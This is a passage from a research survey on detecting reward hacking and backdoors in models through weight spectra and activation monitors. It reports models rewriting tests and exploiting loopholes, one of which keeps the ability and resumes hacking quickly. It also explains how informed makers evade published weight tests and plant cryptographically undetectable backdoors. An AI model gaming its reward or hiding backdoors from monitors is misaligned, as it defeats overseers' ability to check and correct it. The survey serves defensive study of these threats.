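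The spectrum of the activations can change despite this stability, because cosine similarity ignores length and three nearly fixed directions leave thousands of others free to change. Even along a fixed direction, the variance can rise or fall. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts are hacks and their activations are shifted by $m$ along the shortcut direction. By the same formula as for poisoned examples, the gap between the two groups adds a variance of $p(1-p)m^2$. This is $0.25m^2$ when half of the attempts are hacks, but only about $0.001m^2$ when 99.9% are.

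A covariance test could work best halfway through training and miss a model that almost always cheats, because its mean activation has shifted and centring the activations removes that shift. To detect the shift, the tester has to compare the model's mean activation with the base model's, as the Mahalanobis distance does when it uses the base model's mean.

A weight difference can also have large singular values while leaving these three directions almost unchanged, so stable directions don't imply a stable weight spectrum.

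### Signs before the hacking starts

Activations may also reveal that a model has learned how to cheat before it cheats often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests but below 0.1 on a complete set that training never used.

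At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of programs and tested three abilities by asking whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit them. Two other language models graded the replies. The researchers then found directions in the activations, recorded just before each reply, that separated high grades from low ones. These directions predicted high grades on new examples with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the signals for the three abilities emerged at about steps 22, 43 and 96, while frequent hacking began at about step 164.

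That is a long warning, but the directions come from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. Someone monitoring a new run would need directions from an earlier run, and these might not carry over. The method is also supervised, since it needs graded replies. Removing the directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected coding accuracy, which is evidence that they contribute to the cheating.

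### Recognising a training objective from the weights

All these monitors run a model. A test that uses only the weights would have to detect what training had taught the model to pursue. Paul (2026) attempted something similar with 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*.

Ten healthy adapters were trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen others were trained by direct preference optimisation with the preferences reversed, eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul built ten more by inserting steering directions into the weights without training, and took four from an earlier project.

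The classifier uses the size of each weight change, the shape of its spectrum (including its effective rank), and the cosine similarity between its top left singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter. It needs labelled examples of every kind of adapter. It separated every pair of kinds with an AUC of 1.00, but the healthy adapters were trained by a different method from the others, so in comparisons involving healthy adapters the classifier may only have detected the training method.

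The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences is fairer, because both groups used the same method and settings. However, its test set had only five adapters, three of one kind and two of the other, so a random score would have a one in ten chance of separating the two kinds perfectly in the right order. The adapters in each group also seem to have shared a random seed and 200 training examples, differing mainly in how long they were trained. The classifier may therefore have detected those examples instead of the objective. Training new adapters for the same objectives on different examples would show which it detected.

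The classifier's coefficients for directions were, on average, 10 times as large as those for the shape of the spectrum and 30 times as large as those for its size. In a pilot experiment, an adapter trained for 600 steps had an average norm and effective rank within 4% of the healthy values, although its behaviour had changed more than that of any adapter trained for less time. An analyst who checked only norm and effective rank would probably have judged it healthy.

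When Paul applied a classifier trained on the reversed-preference adapters to the steered ones, the AUC was 0.00. It rated every steered adapter as healthier than every adapter with reversed preferences. But the steered adapters produced only gibberish, so this result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other methods that work.

The study doesn't test reward hacking. Paul trained the adapters and so knew each one's objective, but someone who downloads a model may not know what reward it was trained on or what that reward was meant to encourage.

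### Why the weights cannot settle it

Suppose two companies train identical coding models with the same reward, one point for each program that passes its tests, and both models learn to rewrite the tests. This is reward hacking at the first company, which wanted working programs, but not at the second, which looks for weaknesses in automatic graders and wanted a model that exploits them.

The two models have the same weights, so they have the same spectra and the same activations on any input. Any detector that uses only these must classify both models the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them, because the model is a hack under one company's intention but not under the other's. Knowing the training reward doesn't help, because both companies used the same one.

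Working detectors get information about the intended behavior from outside the activation and weight statistics. InfoRM uses human preferences, Wilhelm and colleagues use examples of hacking, and Wu and Tang use sentences that contrast shortcuts with honest work. Beigi and colleagues can count hacks only because they have a complete set of tests that represents the intended behavior.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups answers without labels, using the gradients that training on them would produce. The grouping does not identify which group is hacking, so a judge has to read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decide, based on what the task was for. In the experiments, strong language models did this without knowing the loophole, by looking for suspicious reasoning.

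The identification problem rules out a detector that is right under every possible intention, but some intentions are more common than others. Most people who train coding models, for example, want working programs. If 99 of every 100 models that rewrite their tests had makers who didn't want this, a detector that recognised the behaviour perfectly would be right about 99% of the models it flagged. Even a statistic that can't establish whether a model is reward hacking can pick out a layer or an answer that changed in an unusual way, so that someone who knows the intention can inspect it.

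Detecting reward hacking from these statistics requires knowing what ordinary reinforcement learning does to a model. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), its weight changes typically have one very large singular value, followed by a rapid drop and then a steady decline. A single dominant direction is therefore not a reason to suspect reward hacking. A falling activation rank isn't either, since it also occurred in Tülu.

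The best comparison is a model trained on the same tasks with no opportunity to cheat. Wu and Tang trained pairs of models, one with the opportunity to cheat and one without. Comparing the spectra of the models' weight differences, over several random seeds, would directly test whether cheating leaves a spectral trace. Outside a research project, usually only the developer could train the comparison model.

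A model that has mostly stopped reward hacking may still be able to do it. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was hacking 40% of the time to the complete tests, its hack rate fell to 3%. But when they questioned it about fixed examples of hacks, it still identified and explained the exploit in about 73% of cases, almost as often as before the switch. After they restored the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Someone who saw only the 3% hack rate might dismiss a warning from the model's activations or weights as a false alarm, even though the model could quickly start hacking again.

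## What happens when the model's maker knows the test

A detector's success rate depends on who caused the fault and what that person knew. A developer who causes a failure by accident, such as by stopping training too early or leaving a loophole in the reward, isn't trying to make the weights look normal, so a statistic that revealed past failures has a fair chance of revealing similar ones. A poisoner, who slips examples into data that somebody else will train on, wants to stay hidden but doesn't control the weights and may never have heard of spectral tests. An informed maker trains or edits the model, knows the test, and can run it before releasing the model.

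Most published success rates for detection were measured on accidental failures and on backdoors whose makers ignored the test, so they are weak evidence of how well a test works against a maker who knows about it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that designers should assume the attacker moves last, because an attacker can adapt to a defence once it exists.

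### Why a published statistic can stop working

A weight test applies a formula to a model's weight file. A maker who knows the formula can compute the score during training and make a normal score one of the training goals.

A maker who knows the test can evade it only if some set of weights has both the hidden behaviour and a normal score. In a large network, the spectrum leaves most of the weights' degrees of freedom unconstrained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. Even if a test required every singular value to match a clean model's exactly, the singular directions could still vary, and they account for more than 99.9% of the matrix's degrees of freedom. Most choices of directions would ruin the model, but a small hidden behaviour needs very little of this freedom. Rescaling neurons can also change the spectrum without changing any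 of the model's answers.

A network with spare capacity, meaning more weights than its task requires, can do the task equally well in many ways, and some of these may let the maker include the extra behaviour without producing an unusual score. Khilar cites a 2024 study by Huster and colleagues, who observed that poisoning in such models may be hidden well enough to resist weight analysis altogether. This may be part of why detection gets worse as models grow.

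In Khilar's own stress tests, trigger recovery succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on both sets of models built by adversaries who knew the test (0 of 16 and 0 of 2), in some cases without the backdoor being weakened.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no efficient test can detect a hidden backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets the company change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

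Two later papers extend this work: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The table lists each result's assumptions.

| Result | Kind of network | What the maker controls | What the detector sees | Which detectors fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The whole model | Only answers to its queries | All efficient ones |
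| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Only the random numbers used in training | All weights and the training data | All efficient ones |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | The weights, by direct editing | All weights | All efficient ones |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The random numbers for that layer | All weights | All, even with unlimited computing power |

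An efficient detector's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The spectral tests are efficient in this sense, because computing singular values takes polynomial time. The signature result matters less here because it assumes a detector that can't read the weights. Anyone who can read them would easily find the signature check, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

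One of the random-feature constructions uses the spiked covariance model. In an honest network, the hidden layer's weights are pure noise. In the backdoored one, they vary more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting whether such a direction exists is the Sparse PCA detection problem, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when the extra variance is small enough. With unlimited time, an auditor could often solve it by trying every possible set of coordinates, but there are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 coordinates out of 1,000. Goldwasser et al. conclude that spectral methods such as those of Tran et al. and Hayase et al. would miss these backdoors.

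The proof assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, which nobody has proved. The theorem describes what happens as layers become very wide, so it gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size. It also covers networks whose hidden layers are left random, while the hidden layers of modern networks are trained.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a setting closer to ordinary practice. Their backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10. Across all their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is about 56% accuracy if clean and backdoored models are equally common.

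Their proof, however, compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise in its weights, not with the original. They argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound test must accept it. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights don't occur naturally. This objection is serious in practice because a model repository could refuse any model with unexplained noise and put up with some false alarms. The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and someone who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. Eggen and colleagues report negligible losses for their own backdoors in modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable.

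The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The maker can use it to produce two different images that the network treats as nearly identical, but not to trigger a chosen behaviour. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the detector because honestly trained networks of this type contain such patterns too. An exhaustive search would find one in either kind of network, without showing whether the maker knew about it.

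The planted and honest weights follow slightly different distributions. If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs, the total variation distance between the distributions is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. For $n = 100m$ this bound is 0.1, so the best possible detector would be right at most about 55% of the time, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

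None of the three results for visible weights covers an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends to language models, but it is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

### What makes a backdoor detectable

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees the whole model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker may change the model in any way, but the trigger is random and the model's answers may change on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

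$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product of VC and that fraction is 0.001, and the defender is almost always right. At one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

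Rarer backdoors are easier to catch here because the defender can learn from the model's answers to random inputs and predict its answer to the suspicious one. When the backdoor is rare, the random inputs almost never trigger it, so the prediction reflects the original behaviour and differs from the model's actual answer when the trigger is present. Large networks can have a VC dimension in the billions, so for them the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers.

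Limits on the defender's computing power also affect whether a defence is possible. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that the defender learns nothing useful from its inner workings.

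They also give a structural test that an informed attacker can't evade. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and the test flags inputs that need too many questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. But a change that affects very few inputs requires a deep endpoint in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original is unlikely to have one at a randomly chosen trigger. Nobody has proved that backdoors in an ordinary trained network have a similar link to its spectrum.

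Pichler and colleagues consider a poisoner who replaces a share $\gamma$ of $N$ training examples and leaves the training procedure alone. If clean and poisoned models are equally common, any detector's error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

where TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. With 10 poisoned examples on average and a distance of 0.02, the error rate is at least 40%, even for a detector that sees the training data and knows both distributions. With 100 such examples the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. The bound therefore matters only for small amounts of poison that closely resemble clean data.

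Their other result concerns universal detectors, which must work without knowledge of the attacker's strategy. For data the size of CIFAR-10 images, such a detector would need at least $10^{3697}$ training examples to keep its error rate at or below 10% against every possible attack, even if clean and poisoned data hardly overlapped. This worst-case result means that every universal detector has some attack it can't catch, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific cases.

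### Why poisoning is weaker than editing the weights

Someone who can only poison the data may not be able to use cryptography this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) starts from the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If poisoning succeeds, the training procedure has learned this rule from labelled examples, because the resulting model applies it to new inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

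Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models applied this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85 to 93%. The other rule depended on the remainder after multiplying every number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. The models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both attacker and defender stayed at about 50%, which is chance. For three backdoors from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, the average accuracies of attacker and defender differed by at most 2 percentage points.

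The theorem rules out a backdoor that is easy to install by poisoning but impossible to learn from examples. However, an auditor who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered inputs to learn from, let alone thousands. Kaneko showed that an existing trigger-inversion method could supply usable ones for simpler rules, but it became less reliable as the rules grew more complex. The theorem also covers only information that enters through the labels of poisoned data, so it doesn't apply to a maker who edits the weights or tampers with the randomness.

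Khilar presents the recovery of triggers from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's theorem. The connection is loose, because the theorem is about learning a rule from labelled examples. A backdoor can be easy to learn from examples and still leave no trace in a particular weight statistic.

### What a defender can do

A defender can start by letting the suspect model's weights influence the test as little as possible. If the weights determine which layers the test examines, the maker can keep the test away from the backdoor. Khilar tried three rules that used the suspect's weights to choose the layers. Disguises that took little effort defeated two of them, and the third narrowly survived. A nearly fixed choice of layers did better on one set of four disguised models, recovering all four triggers while one of the three rules recovered only one. But Khilar had used these same models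 to select the fixed choice, so the comparison favours it. Informed adversaries also defeated the fixed choice.

Reporting several candidates instead of one may also help. In eight of the models built to evade the test, the trigger token no longer had the highest overall score but still ranked first in at least one of the ten places scanned. Khilar calculates that a list of ten tokens, the top one from each place, would have included the trigger every time. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause. A clean model would also produce ten tokens, so the auditor would still have to test them. An attacker who knew about the list could also try to evade it.

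Missing false-alarm rates are a common problem. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models.

A defender can also combine weight tests with tests of behaviour. An informed maker can try to evade both at once, but may sacrifice more of the model's abilities, since Khilar reports that evasions which constrain behaviour tend to reduce them. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. This is advice from the TrojAI programme rather than a measured result for the whole combination.

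Trying to remove a backdoor without first detecting it has had mixed results. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened some backdoors but not others. Eggen and colleagues tried five established defences, and none neutralised their backdoor without making the model unusable. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input. This can work if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

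Records of training could provide evidence that is missing from the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company training a model could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant a backdoor. The client could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and the proposal remains untested on large models. It suits a client that specifies the algorithm and only rents computing power, but a client that relies on the company to design the training would still have to trust the design.
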